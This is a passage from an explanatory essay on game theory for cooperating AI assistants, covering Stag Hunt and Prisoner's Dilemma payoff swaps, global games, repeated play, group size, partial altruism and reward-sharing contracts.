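2. If the renter's assistant has received no message, it is 99% likely that the owner's has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking. The renter's assistant therefore hides.
3. Suppose the owner's assistant has the Stag Hunt ranking but has received no confirmation. Either its message went missing, which had a probability of 1%, or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing, which had a probability of 0.99%. The first explanation is slightly more likely, and in that case the renter's assistant hides. The chance of disclosure is at most 49.75%, just below the threshold of 50%, so the owner's assistant hides too.
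4. Suppose the renter's assistant has received the first message but no reply to its confirmation. Either the confirmation went missing, in which case the owner's assistant hides, or the reply did. The odds are the same as before, so the renter's assistant hides.

The same argument applies to any number of messages, so the assistants never disclose, even though on average 99 messages arrive before one goes missing. If the first message were certain to arrive and both assistants knew this, they could both disclose.

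The result depends on the confidence threshold. If T is 2.9 instead of 3, the threshold is 47.6%, and the argument fails at the third step. An equilibrium then exists in which the owner's assistant discloses whenever it has the Stag Hunt ranking, and the renter's assistant discloses whenever the first message arrives.

The argument also requires the assistants to reason through every step and to expect each other to do so. An assistant that stopped reasoning after ten steps might well disclose after receiving twenty messages. The exact timing of the messages matters less. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing and may hold when players choose whether to send messages.

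Cooperation doesn't require common knowledge. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains a weaker condition called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. If it is common p-belief that the game is the workshop Stag Hunt, and p is at least the confidence threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both assistants disclose. When T is 3.9, p must be at least 91% at every level of belief.

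### Risk dominance and global games

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria also uses a threshold of one half. In a symmetric two-by-two game, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose either action, according to lecture notes from MIT. Cooperation is risk-dominant in a Stag Hunt if R − T is larger than P − S. In the workshop these differences are equal, so any increase in T makes hiding risk-dominant.

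When the players' payoffs differ, the test takes what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Suppose the renter's margin is 5, the owner's is 0.3, and P − S is 1 for both. The product is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for joint disclosure and 1 × 1 = 1 for joint hiding, so joint disclosure is risk-dominant. Under this test, a large margin for one player can make up for a small margin for the other, which it couldn't do when the danger was a swap.

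Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone over the risk-dominant one, although they recognised that this was hard to justify. But Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) concluded in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that slight uncertainty about payoffs can force players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other one is better for both.

In their paper on stag hunts, hunting hares is worth x, whatever the other hunter does. Hunting the stag is worth 1 if both hunters do it and 0 otherwise, so the confidence threshold is x. Each hunter estimates x with a small error.

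A hunter who estimates x at more than 1 hunts hares, because even a successful stag hunt would be worth less. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 1, there is a 50% chance that the other hunter's estimate is higher and that the other hunts hares. On average, the stag is therefore worth at most 0.5, while the hares are worth 1, so this hunter also chooses hares, as does one whose estimate is slightly lower. Each hunter can now expect the other to choose hares at this lower estimate too, and repeating the argument lowers the estimate further until it reaches 0.5.

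The same reasoning works upwards from estimates below 0, where hunting the stag is always better. Hunters therefore choose hares if their estimate is above 0.5 and the stag if it is below. If x is 0.6, both hunters hunt hares even when they know its value almost exactly and know that the stag would be better for both, so making the errors smaller doesn't help.

This result needs several assumptions:

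- Both players estimate the same uncertain quantity, with separate errors.
- The possible values include some for which each action is dominant. If everyone knew that x was between 0.3 and 0.8, the argument would have nowhere to start.
- Both players know how the errors arise and rule out dominated actions step by step.
- Private estimates are precise compared with public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note that public information such as prices can bring back several equilibria.

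The distribution of the errors hardly matters in games with two players and two actions, but *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that it may determine which equilibrium survives in larger games.

Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the same answer without the step-by-step reasoning, by treating the other player as equally likely to choose either action. But people don't reliably follow the theory. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which only half of the participants chose the action from an equilibrium that was both risk-dominant and better for everyone.

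Separate doubts about each player have a milder effect. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across a hare too tempting to ignore. Two hunters can still cooperate if each one's chance of meeting no such hare is at least x. The same condition applies to an assistant that suspects the other of having the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, so a small suspicion is harmless if the margin is large enough.

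Independent errors in the assistants' payoffs work in a similar way. In the previous section, an assistant hid if its learned T exceeded its learned R, which happened 7.9% of the time when each error had a standard deviation of 0.5. If both assistants know this and allow for each other's errors, each hides about 11% of the time in the most cooperative equilibrium. With a standard deviation of 1, allowing for each other's errors raises the rate from 24% to 50%, even in the most cooperative equilibrium. Larger errors therefore do about as much damage through the assistants' expectations as they do directly.

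An AI agent's doubts can be shared or separate, depending on their source. Two assistants that estimate local rents from different data resemble the hunters counting hares. A quirk in one assistant's training is more like a chance encounter with a hare. If the assistants are identical copies with the same data, and both know it, they reach the same estimate and each knows the other's. The global-games argument then doesn't apply, and both joint disclosure and joint hiding remain possible.

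## Do repetition and larger groups make cooperation more fragile?

So far the two assistants have negotiated only once. If the renter wants the workshop every summer, the assistants will negotiate again, and each can respond next year to what the other does now. Repetition usually makes cooperation less fragile and can undo the effect of a swap. Adding agents usually makes cooperation more fragile, because there are more sets of preferences to get wrong.

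### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose errors have raised T from 3 to 4.1 for both assistants, just above R = 4, while P and S are still 2 and 1. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single negotiation both would hide. But suppose another negotiation follows each one with probability w, and both assistants use permanent retaliation, meaning each discloses until the other hides and then hides forever.

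An assistant that always discloses gets R now, R in the next round with probability w, R in the round after that with probability w², and so on. This adds up to R / (1 − w). An assistant that hides now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP / (1 − w) in total. Disclosing is at least as good when

R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

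In the example this is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05, so a 5% chance of meeting again is enough. The same formula applies if the assistants are certain to meet again but care less about later rounds. In that case, w is the weight they give to the next round relative to the current one. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) introduced the general result that enough weight on the future can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the single round.

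If only the owner's assistant has the error, only that assistant needs a reason to keep disclosing. Maor (2010) notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that when players weight the future differently, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if each player's weight on the future is above a threshold. The renter's assistant still prefers R to T, so its threshold is zero.

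With larger errors, cooperation requires more weight on the future. If T is 5, w must be at least one third, and if T is 6, at least one half.

These thresholds apply when each assistant is certain that the other will cooperate until provoked. To see what happens when they are uncertain, we can treat the whole series of negotiations as one two-by-two game in which each assistant chooses between permanent retaliation and always hiding. The table gives the first assistant's total payoffs when w is 0.5.

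| First assistant | Second retaliates | Second always hides |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliates | 8 | 3 |
| Always hides | 6.1 | 4 |

The totals have the Stag Hunt ranking, so repetition has reversed the swap. As in the Stag Hunt, cooperating again requires confidence in the other player. The threshold from the previous section, applied to the totals, is as follows.

| Chance of another round | Gain from retaliating instead of always hiding, if the other retaliates | Confidence needed that the other retaliates |
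|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 90% | 17.9 | 5% |

A 5% chance of another round is therefore enough to sustain cooperation only if an assistant is almost certain the other will cooperate. At about 35%, the confidence needed falls to one half, the same as in the original single negotiation with correct payoffs. Above that, assistants with the small payoff error need less trust to cooperate than they would in the original negotiation.

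People's behaviour fits the stricter test better. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments in which 2,415 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it couldn't. But cooperation was very low in one treatment that easily met this condition, with a 75% chance of another round. In that treatment, S, the payoff for cooperating alone, was extremely low. S doesn't appear in the formula for w, but it matters to anyone who isn't sure what the other player will do.

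Communication reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. In the experiments in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023), participants cooperated more when they could communicate, but raising the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) still increased cooperation with or without communication.

### Where retaliation fails

In the original Stag Hunt, it does no harm if both assistants know which negotiation will be their last, because joint disclosure is an equilibrium of every round. After the swap, this knowledge leads both to hide in every round. If the tenth negotiation is the last, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both assistants hide. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they hide in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. One flipped assistant is enough for this argument, because joint hiding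 is then the only equilibrium of a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument also works if the players share only the knowledge of an upper limit on the number of rounds.

But the argument is fragile because it requires each assistant to be certain that the other will follow it, and that the other is equally certain. A slight chance that the other will return cooperation can make it rational to cooperate until near the end. Hiding in the last round also gains only 0.1, so two assistants that ignore gains this small can disclose throughout. Human players typically cooperate in games with a fixed end until the end approaches.

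Retaliation also fails if nobody notices the defection. The renter may never find out that the owner could have offered different dates. Suppose hiding comes to light with probability d. Hiding once still gains T − R, but it now puts later cooperation at risk only with probability d, so the condition becomes

w ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + d(R − P)).

With T at 4.1, the required weight is 5% if hiding is always discovered, 33% if it is discovered one time in ten, and 83% if it is discovered one time in a hundred. If hiding is never discovered, no weight is enough.

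The opposite mistake is to punish an assistant that disclosed. If this happens in 1% of negotiations, permanent retaliation ends cooperation after about 100 rounds on average. But deterring a gain as small as 0.1 doesn't require such a harsh punishment. A single round of joint hiding lowers an assistant's payoff by 2, so the threat of one such round is enough if w is at least 0.05, almost the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. A false accusation then interrupts cooperation for one round instead of ending it. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, people still managed to cooperate even though each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed in most treatments.

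Chicken creates a different problem, because the threat to hide forever is not believable. Suppose the deal collapses when both assistants hide, so that P is 1 and S is 2. An assistant that retaliates by hiding gets 1 as long as the other keeps hiding, but it could get 2 by giving way. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that the simplest punishments work because they switch to an equilibrium of the single round, and joint defection isn't one in Chicken.

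If both assistants have flipped, they can switch to the equilibrium in which the injured side hides and the offender discloses. The offender then gets a payoff of 2 in every later round, so a weight of about 0.05 is again enough to deter hiding. But this works only if the offender accepts its punishment and discloses.

If only the owner's assistant has flipped, even this option disappears. The only equilibrium of a single round is then a one-sided win for the owner's assistant, so switching to it would not punish that assistant. The renter's assistant can still punish by hiding for one round, but it would get at most 3 in that round, compared with 4 if it forgave an owner's assistant that had gone back to disclosing. It therefore has a reason to punish only if it expects that forgiving would lead to being exploited in every later round. Forgiving would then gain it 1 now and lose it 2 in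 each later round, so punishing is worthwhile only if the renter's assistant gives the next round at least one third as much weight as the current one, even though its own preferences are correct.

Repetition therefore changes which errors are dangerous. The order of P and S does not affect whether joint disclosure is an equilibrium in a single round, but in a repeated game with a flipped assistant it determines whether the other side's threat is believable. An error that puts S above P can then end cooperation that depended on the threat.

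### Ten agents instead of two

Now suppose that ten people want to share the workshop, and that each one's assistant can disclose or hide when its user is free. If all ten must disclose for the rota to work, one flipped assistant is enough to ruin it. With the 7.9% error rate calculated earlier for moderate errors, and independent errors, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − 0.079)¹⁰ ≈ 56%,

compared with 15% for two assistants. To bring it back down to 15%, the payoff errors would have to be about a third smaller.

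If eight assistants are enough and the rest keep cooperating, the rota fails only when at least three flip, which has a probability of about 4%. A little slack therefore more than offsets the added risk from the larger group.

Copies of one model with identical errors give a different picture, because either all of them flip or none does.

| Group | Failure with independent errors | Failure with a shared error |
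|---|---|---|
| Two assistants, both needed | 15% | 7.9% |
| Ten assistants, all needed | 56% | 7.9% |
| Ten assistants, eight needed | 4% | 7.9% |

Assistants' tendency to make the same mistakes helps a group that needs every member but hurts one that has assistants to spare. If a task needs eight of ten assistants, the two spares offer no protection against a mistake that all ten make.

The 56% is also too optimistic if the assistants know about each other's errors. Suppose the workshop payoffs carry over, so that disclosing brings 4 if all the others disclose and 1 otherwise, while hiding brings 3 if all the others disclose and 2 otherwise. An assistant should then disclose only if it is at least 50% sure that all nine others will. At an error rate of 7.9%, the chance that none of the nine has flipped is 48%, so even an assistant with correct payoffs would hide, and the rota would fail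 every time. The problem appears in smaller groups too. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* gives an example in which three hunters must cooperate to catch a stag worth 6, while a hare is worth 1. Each hunter's share of the stag is 2, so a hunter should join if the chance that both others will is at least one half. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 71% likely to join.

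Slack also gives assistants a reason to free-ride, which the 4% figure leaves out. Suppose the rota is worth 4 to each user, disclosing lowers a user's payoff by 1, and the rota needs only eight of the ten assistants to disclose. When all ten disclose, each user gets 3. If one assistant hides instead, its user gets 4, because the rota still works. The slack that protects the group from errors therefore makes hiding better for that assistant's user, even though nothing is wrong with the assistant's preferences.

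Once two assistants hide on purpose, the rota works only if all eight others disclose. None of the eight can gain by hiding, since the rota would fail, and neither of the two gains by disclosing. But if each of the eight still has a 7.9% chance of hiding by mistake, the probability of failure rises from 4% to 48%.

The possibility of errors gives the assistants some reason not to free-ride. If nine others intend to disclose and each fails to do so 7.9% of the time, there is a 13% chance that exactly seven succeed, which makes the tenth assistant's disclosure decisive. Disclosing is then worthwhile if the assistant gains at least eight times as much from the rota as it loses by disclosing. In the example it gains only four times as much, so the slack would not last.

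Repetition can discourage free-riding, but how well depends on what the group can see. Wolitzky points out that if everyone observes every action, the weight members must place on the future to sustain cooperation doesn't depend on group size. If the group sees only a combined result, such as the level of pollution in a shared water source, one member's action is hard to detect among the accidents of all the others. Punishing everyone together works worst, because a strict test leads to punishment for accidents, while a lenient one makes any single member's choice very unlikely to affect whether the group is punished. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that under collective punishment, the weight on the future must approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows.

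Agents that meet a different partner each time can retaliate by contagion, where an agent that meets one defector then defects against everyone. This can sustain cooperation if every agent follows the rule, but a single flipped agent that always hides would eventually set off retaliation across the whole population. Wolitzky argues that when even a few players may behave unusually, a community needs punishments aimed at particular individuals, which require a lot of information and communication.

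### Why four payoffs are not enough for three players

In a two-player game, a player's possible payoffs are T, R, P and S. A third player adds two more, because one of the other players may cooperate while the other defects. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2023) calls a player's payoff in this situation G if the player cooperates and W if the player defects. Six payoffs without ties can be ranked in 720 ways, and each ranking allows five swaps of adjacent payoffs instead of three.

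A player's best responses now depend on three comparisons: R with T when both others cooperate, G with W when one does, and S with P when neither does. Civilini and colleagues therefore split each of the four familiar games into two. The table shows how many players cooperate in the pure equilibria when all three rank the payoffs the same way.

| Order of T, R, P and S | If W > G | If G > W |
|---|---|---|
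| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | None or two |
| Chicken | One | Two |
| Stag Hunt | None or all three | None or all three |
| Concord | One or all three | All three |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping G and W can create or remove a partly cooperative equilibrium without changing the order of T, R, P and S. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, call the game a strong dilemma when W > G and a relaxed dilemma when G > W.

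Full cooperation still depends only on R and T, but G and W can determine whether the other players keep cooperating when one player's ranking flips. Suppose an insurer's assistant joins the workshop negotiation, and all three assistants start with the Stag Hunt ranking. The insurer's ranking then flips, and its assistant hides. If the other two have G > W, each would rather keep disclosing as long as the other does, so two of the three assistants can continue to cooperate. If they have W > G, they hide as well.

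Some researchers have claimed that group interactions can support cooperation. Civilini and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to copy neighbours that earn more, and mixed two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas with relaxed three-player ones. Once the share of three-player games passed a critical level, a second stable state suddenly appeared in which at least half the population cooperated, though the population reached it only if enough players cooperated at the start. With T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.1 and G − W = 0.5, the critical share is one third. If half the games have three players, then by their formula cooperation must start above 21% of the population, and it then settles at 79%.

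But the sudden jump doesn't require groups. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, built a model in which every event involves at most two entities and encounters leave short-lived memories. It produced the same jump and critical mass. A review, *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), likewise treats the jump as inconclusive evidence of group interactions, because many systems with reinforcing effects have one. The results still suggest that errors are dangerous in a population near its critical mass, where a few extra defectors can tip everyone into defection.

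Knowing whether G is larger than W doesn't reliably predict how a population will behave, either. In simulations by Sadekar and colleagues, cooperation fell as G dropped towards W, and in some settings it disappeared while G was still above W.

Larger groups make the classification harder still. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) explains that a player's payoff in these games depends on its own action and on how many of the others cooperate. With ten players, there are 20 payoffs and ten comparisons, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of best responses instead of four. The rota that needs eight disclosures has a pattern that none of the four names describes. Hiding is better if six or fewer others disclose, disclosing is better if exactly seven do, and hiding is better if eight or nine do.

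### Games that change as they are played

In the repeated games above, every round has the same payoffs. Often, though, actions in one round change the payoffs in later rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a lakeside property owner who decides each month how much fertiliser to use, after seeing what the neighbours have done and how the lake has changed. Game theorists model such situations as stochastic games, also called Markov games, in which players move between states, each with its own payoffs.

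A swap in such a game could mean at least three things: a change in the ranking of immediate payoffs in one state, such as when the lake is clean; a change in the ranking of total payoffs, counting everything that follows from an action; or a change in the ranking of whole strategies. Leibo and colleagues calculated R, T, P and S for whole strategies in their two video games.

An assistant can have the correct immediate payoffs and still choose wrongly because it misjudges later rounds. In the workshop example, suppose hiding leads to a different state, in which the two sides negotiate through lawyers from then on. Suppose also that this state is in fact as good for the owner as the current one, and that the weight on the next round is 0.9. The owner's assistant has the correct immediate payoffs, under which disclosing to an assistant that discloses is better by 1. If it overestimates the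 new state by e in every later round, the errors add up to 0.9e / (1 − 0.9) = 9e, so hiding looks better once e exceeds about 0.11. In a single negotiation, an error in one payoff would have to exceed 1 to have the same effect.

The half-margin result still applies to any fixed table of total payoffs, provided the errors are in those totals. But there is no established counterpart to the map of 144 games. Even a short stochastic game can have an enormous number of strategies, and researchers have not agreed on a list of such games, a rule for which ones are neighbours, or a way to count the swaps between them. Reducing a game to two strategies per player places it on the old map, but its position depends on which strategies are chosen. For example, the repeated workshop game with T = 4.1 and w = 0.5 is a Stag Hunt if the choice is between permanent retaliation and always hiding, but a Prisoner's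 Dilemma if the choice is between always disclosing and always hiding.

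## Is a dilemma as easy to leave as to enter?

One swap in one assistant's ranking takes the workshop from a Stag Hunt to a strict dilemma. Getting from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium takes a minimum of two swaps, because it isn't an equilibrium in any of the six games one swap away. But the number of swaps is a poor guide to how difficult a repair is. Some repairs require no resources, while others require powers that perhaps nobody involved has.

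### The six neighbours of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A low, middle or high swap can change either player's ranking, T>R>P>S. The table shows the result of each swap in the owner's ranking, with the renter's payoff first. The same swap in the renter's ranking gives the mirror image.

| Swap | Owner's new ranking | New game | Mirror image | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | T>R>S>P | Prisoner's Dilemma–Chicken | Chicken–Prisoner's Dilemma | Only the renter's hides: 4, 2 |
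| Middle | T>P>R>S | Prisoner's Dilemma–Deadlock | Deadlock–Prisoner's Dilemma | Both hide: 2, 3 |
| High | R>T>P>S | Prisoner's Dilemma–Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma | Both hide: 2, 2 |

After the low swap, a collapsed deal is the owner's worst outcome, so his assistant discloses even though the renter's hides. Bruns calls this game Called Bluff. After the middle swap, both assistants still hide, but the owner now prefers that to joint disclosure. No other outcome is better for both, so the dilemma is gone, but only because the owner no longer wants to cooperate. The high swap gives the strict dilemma described earlier, with the roles reversed.

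Four of the six neighbours are not strict dilemmas, so anyone who counted dilemmas would record four escapes. None of them leads to cooperation.

A high swap in each ranking leads to the Stag Hunt, where joint disclosure and joint hiding are both equilibria. A low swap in either ranking then makes joint disclosure the only equilibrium. The player whose ranking changes now prefers disclosing alone to joint hiding, so its assistant discloses regardless of what the other does, and the other does best to disclose as well. Three swaps are therefore needed to make joint disclosure the only equilibrium, and a fourth to make disclosing dominant for both players, as in Concord.

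In the other direction, one player's high swap is enough to destroy cooperation, because it needs both players to be willing.

This makes accidental damage much more likely than accidental repair. In the workshop Stag Hunt, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 stop joint disclosure from being an equilibrium 15% of the time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, errors of the same size make it an equilibrium only 0.6% of the time, because both assistants' rankings have to flip. If the assistants are copies that share their errors, both figures are 7.9%.

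### Correcting the ranking may not restore cooperation

When a single swap creates a dilemma, reversing that swap can end it. For example, if an error in the owner's assistant turned the Stag Hunt into a strict dilemma, correcting the error restores the Stag Hunt.

The assistants may keep hiding even after the error is corrected. Both hid while the error lasted, and joint hiding is also an equilibrium of the corrected game, so an assistant that expects the other to hide has no reason to stop. One swap was enough to end joint disclosure, but guaranteeing its return takes both the correction and a low swap in either ranking. In Concord, by contrast, disclosing is dominant for both assistants again once the error is gone, whatever happened in the meantime.

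### The order of repairs

Bruns uses the map to look for ways to redesign incentives. Enforceable penalties for defecting, or larger rewards for cooperating, can cause the high swaps that turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In an example he takes from the economist Mancur Olson, scholars may not pay for a journal they can read for free, but a scholarly society can tie the payment to something only members get, such as insurance.

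Bruns also warns that a redesign can get stuck halfway. If one player already gets its best outcome in an intermediate game, it has no reason to agree to the next step.

The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose a mediator wants to move the workshop from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game where joint disclosure is the only equilibrium, using a high swap in each ranking and a low swap in the renter's. Of the six possible orders, three give the owner's assistant a one-sided win along the way, and the owner would lose by going further. A fourth passes through a game with no pure equilibrium. Only the two orders that leave the low swap until last avoid both problems. The mediator should make joint disclosure more attractive to both sides before reducing the renter's fear of a collapsed deal.

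Bruns observes that Chicken may be easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is closer to Concord, needing one swap per player instead of two. But a player who expects to win at Chicken may not want it solved.

The remedy also has to suit the game. Bruns and Kimmich note that punishment may help in some dilemmas but do harm in coordination problems, where players may lack trust or shared expectations.

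### Partial altruism

Suppose a developer makes both assistants care about the other user. Each now values its own user's payoff plus a fraction a of the other's. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The payoffs become

- R: 3 + 3a
- T: 5 + 0a = 5
- P: 1 + a
- S: 0 + 5a

S exceeds P when 5a > 1 + a, which means a is above one quarter. R exceeds T when 3 + 3a > 5, which means a is above two thirds. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma when a is below one quarter, Chicken when a is between one quarter and two thirds, and Concord when a is between two thirds and 1.

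Moderate altruism thus removes fear before greed. In each of the two one-sided equilibria of Chicken, the users' original payoffs are 5 and 0. Their total is 5, up from 2 when both assistants were selfish, but the user who gets 0 is worse off than before.

The assistants may also differ in how altruistic they are. The table lists the users' own equilibrium payoffs, leaving out the altruistic part, with the renter's payoff first.

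| Renter's assistant | Owner's a below 1/4 | Owner's a from 1/4 to 2/3 | Owner's a above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a below 1/4** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **a from 1/4 to 2/3** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **a above 2/3** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the owner's assistant stays the same, the renter never gains from making hers more altruistic. The four corners of the table contain the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Two users who each choose between a selfish assistant and a very altruistic one therefore face the same dilemma that altruism was supposed to solve. Altruism solves it only if someone can set the preferences of both assistants, or if both users already care about each other.

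The payoffs determine which game, if any, comes between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Concord. Fear disappears when a exceeds (P − S) / (T − P), and greed disappears when a exceeds (T − R) / (R − S). If greed disappears first, the players pass through a Stag Hunt instead of Chicken, as they did in the earlier example where cooperation depended on beliefs about altruism. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both thresholds are one half, so the game changes directly from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Concord.

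*On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) describes these three routes for populations in which successful behaviour spreads. On the route through Chicken, cooperation can increase continuously instead of suddenly, and the altruism example fits this pattern. The mixture of cooperators and defectors that the population settles into contains a share of cooperators equal to

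(4a − 1) / (1 + a).

This share rises from 0 at a = 1/4 to 15% at a = 0.3, two thirds at a = 0.5 and 100% at a = 2/3. Partial altruism therefore helps more in a large population that settles into such a mixture than between two assistants that settle on a one-sided win.

Taxes on defection have a similar effect. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of between 1 and 2 for hiding produces Chicken, and a fine of more than 2 produces Concord. For example, a fine of 1.5 lowers T to 3.5 and P to −0.5, so T is still above R but P is now below S.

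### Sharing rewards

Players can also align their interests by contract. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), players agree in advance to keep a share s of whatever they earn and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is dominant for everyone.

In the example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, joint cooperation still gives each player 3, because the two transfers cancel out. A player that defects alone keeps 5s and the other receives 5(1 − s). Cooperation is dominant if it is better against a cooperator and against a defector:

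- 3 > 5s, so s < 0.6
- 5(1 − s) > 1, so s < 0.8

The self-interest level is therefore 0.6, the point at which a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other cooperates. This is the same boundary as in the altruism example, since a player that keeps 60% of its own reward and gets 40% of the other's weights the other's reward two thirds as much as its own. If the players keep between 60% and 80% of their own rewards, the contract turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken.

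Unlike altruism, a contract doesn't leave the first player to adopt it open to exploitation, because it takes effect only if both players sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, signing can raise a player's payoff from 1 to 3, and the player is no worse off if the other refuses. Contracts are harder to agree on in Chicken because, as Willis and colleagues point out, a player who expects the other to give way has no reason to trade its best payoff for the payoff from joint cooperation.

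The method also requires that each player's cooperation raise the total payoff, whatever the others do. The original workshop Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, doesn't meet this condition. When both assistants hide, the total is 4, and it stays at 4 if one of them discloses instead. So even if the two users split everything equally, an assistant would be indifferent between disclosing and hiding when the other hides.

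Equal percentages aren't always best, so Willis and colleagues let each player choose how much of its reward goes to each of the others. They use a linear program to make the smallest share that any player keeps as large as possible. Each player's shares, including the share it keeps, have to add up to 100%. After the transfers, cooperating also has to be at least as good as defecting for every player, whatever the others do. This requires 12 comparisons for three players and more than a million for 17. Solving the 17-player case took about 86 seconds on a laptop, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

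Unequal transfers sometimes let players keep more of their own payoffs than equal sharing does, as two three-player examples show. In both, a player who defects gains 1 but fails to create a benefit of 3 for others. If that benefit is split between the other two players, everyone can keep at most 60%. If it all goes to the next player in a circle, equal sharing still allows only 60%, but players can keep 75% if each one pays only the player whose cooperation benefits it.

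A contract that secures cooperation may still be hard to agree on. Willis and colleagues describe a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times the other's, so joint cooperation gives them 9 and 3. To make cooperation dominant, the richer player has to give up half its reward. The poorer player needs only a ninth of that half as an incentive, but if the richer player took back the rest, it would want to defect again. If the poorer player receives all of it, both end up with 6. The richer player does better than the 3 it gets from joint defection, but it could reasonably ask for more. Willis and colleagues suggest that a neutral "lawyer" could hold the surplus and divide it by an agreed rule among those who cooperated. The richer player could then get 8 and the poorer 4, without a new temptation to defect.

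### Sharing among many players

Willis and colleagues extended the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups in four ways, which differ in who benefits from whose cooperation. With ten players, a benefit of 3 and a gain of 1 from defecting, their formulas give the following results.

| Who benefits from a player's cooperation? | Share kept with equal transfers | Share kept with the best unequal transfers |
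|---|---|---|
| Only one neighbour in a circle | 25% | 75% |
| Everyone equally | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone, but near neighbours most | 25% | about 43% or more |
| One central player deals separately with each of the others | 25% | 25% |

Unequal transfers help most when each player depends on only a few others. In the circle, the share stays at 75% however many players join. When everyone affects everyone equally, the share falls towards zero as the group grows, because no single beneficiary gains enough to supply much of the reward another player needs to cooperate. The central player has a similar problem because it has to motivate all the others at once.

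The share of its own reward that each player keeps can fall without players having to care more about each other. With equal transfers among ten players, each keeps 25% and gets about 8% of every other player's reward. Each therefore gives its own reward three times as much weight as any other player's, as in the two-player game. But each player has to transfer more of its reward, which matters if transfers are costly or hard to enforce.

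Sharing alone may not be enough when the group does best with a few defectors. In the ten-person rota that needs only eight assistants to disclose, the total payoff is highest when exactly two hide, but equal shares can't determine which two. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game with the same problem. When players keep up to 60%, each of the three outcomes with a single defector is an equilibrium, but the players have no basis for choosing among them. If they choose the defector in advance, unequal transfers can make that outcome dominant, but each player can then keep at most 27%.

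### Can agents learn their way out?

Agents that have learned to defect may not respond to better incentives. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) tested this in three video games where agents can cooperate to varying degrees. In one, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and a patch they strip bare never recovers. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more picked everything and all did badly.

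The researchers first trained selfish agents that shared none of their reward, then gradually increased how much they shared as training continued. This test was demanding because cooperation had to replace behaviour the agents had already learned. In one game with seven agents, the average total reward was 208 when each agent kept 46% of its own reward, 295 when it kept 33%, and 540 when it kept 29%. The total did not improve when agents kept even less, so the self-interest level for that game is about 29%.

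The researchers set the shares in these experiments, but *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents learn them. Each agent starts selfish and tries small changes in how it mixes its reward with the others'. If a change makes its results worse, it moves away from that change. Mixing doesn't change the total reward, so the agents can't improve their results by inventing extra reward.

The method needs no central planner, and it improved outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a traffic network and several other settings. But it penalises agents for sharing, which can keep them from cooperating fully. Willis and colleagues note that in some experiments its agents earned less in total than optimally cooperative ones.

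### The price of an outside promise

An outsider who can't change the rules of a game may still be able to change its outcome. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider who can't fine players or forbid any action, and can only promise to pay them if certain outcomes occur. The players trust these promises. The price of an outcome is the total the outsider actually has to pay to make rational players choose it.

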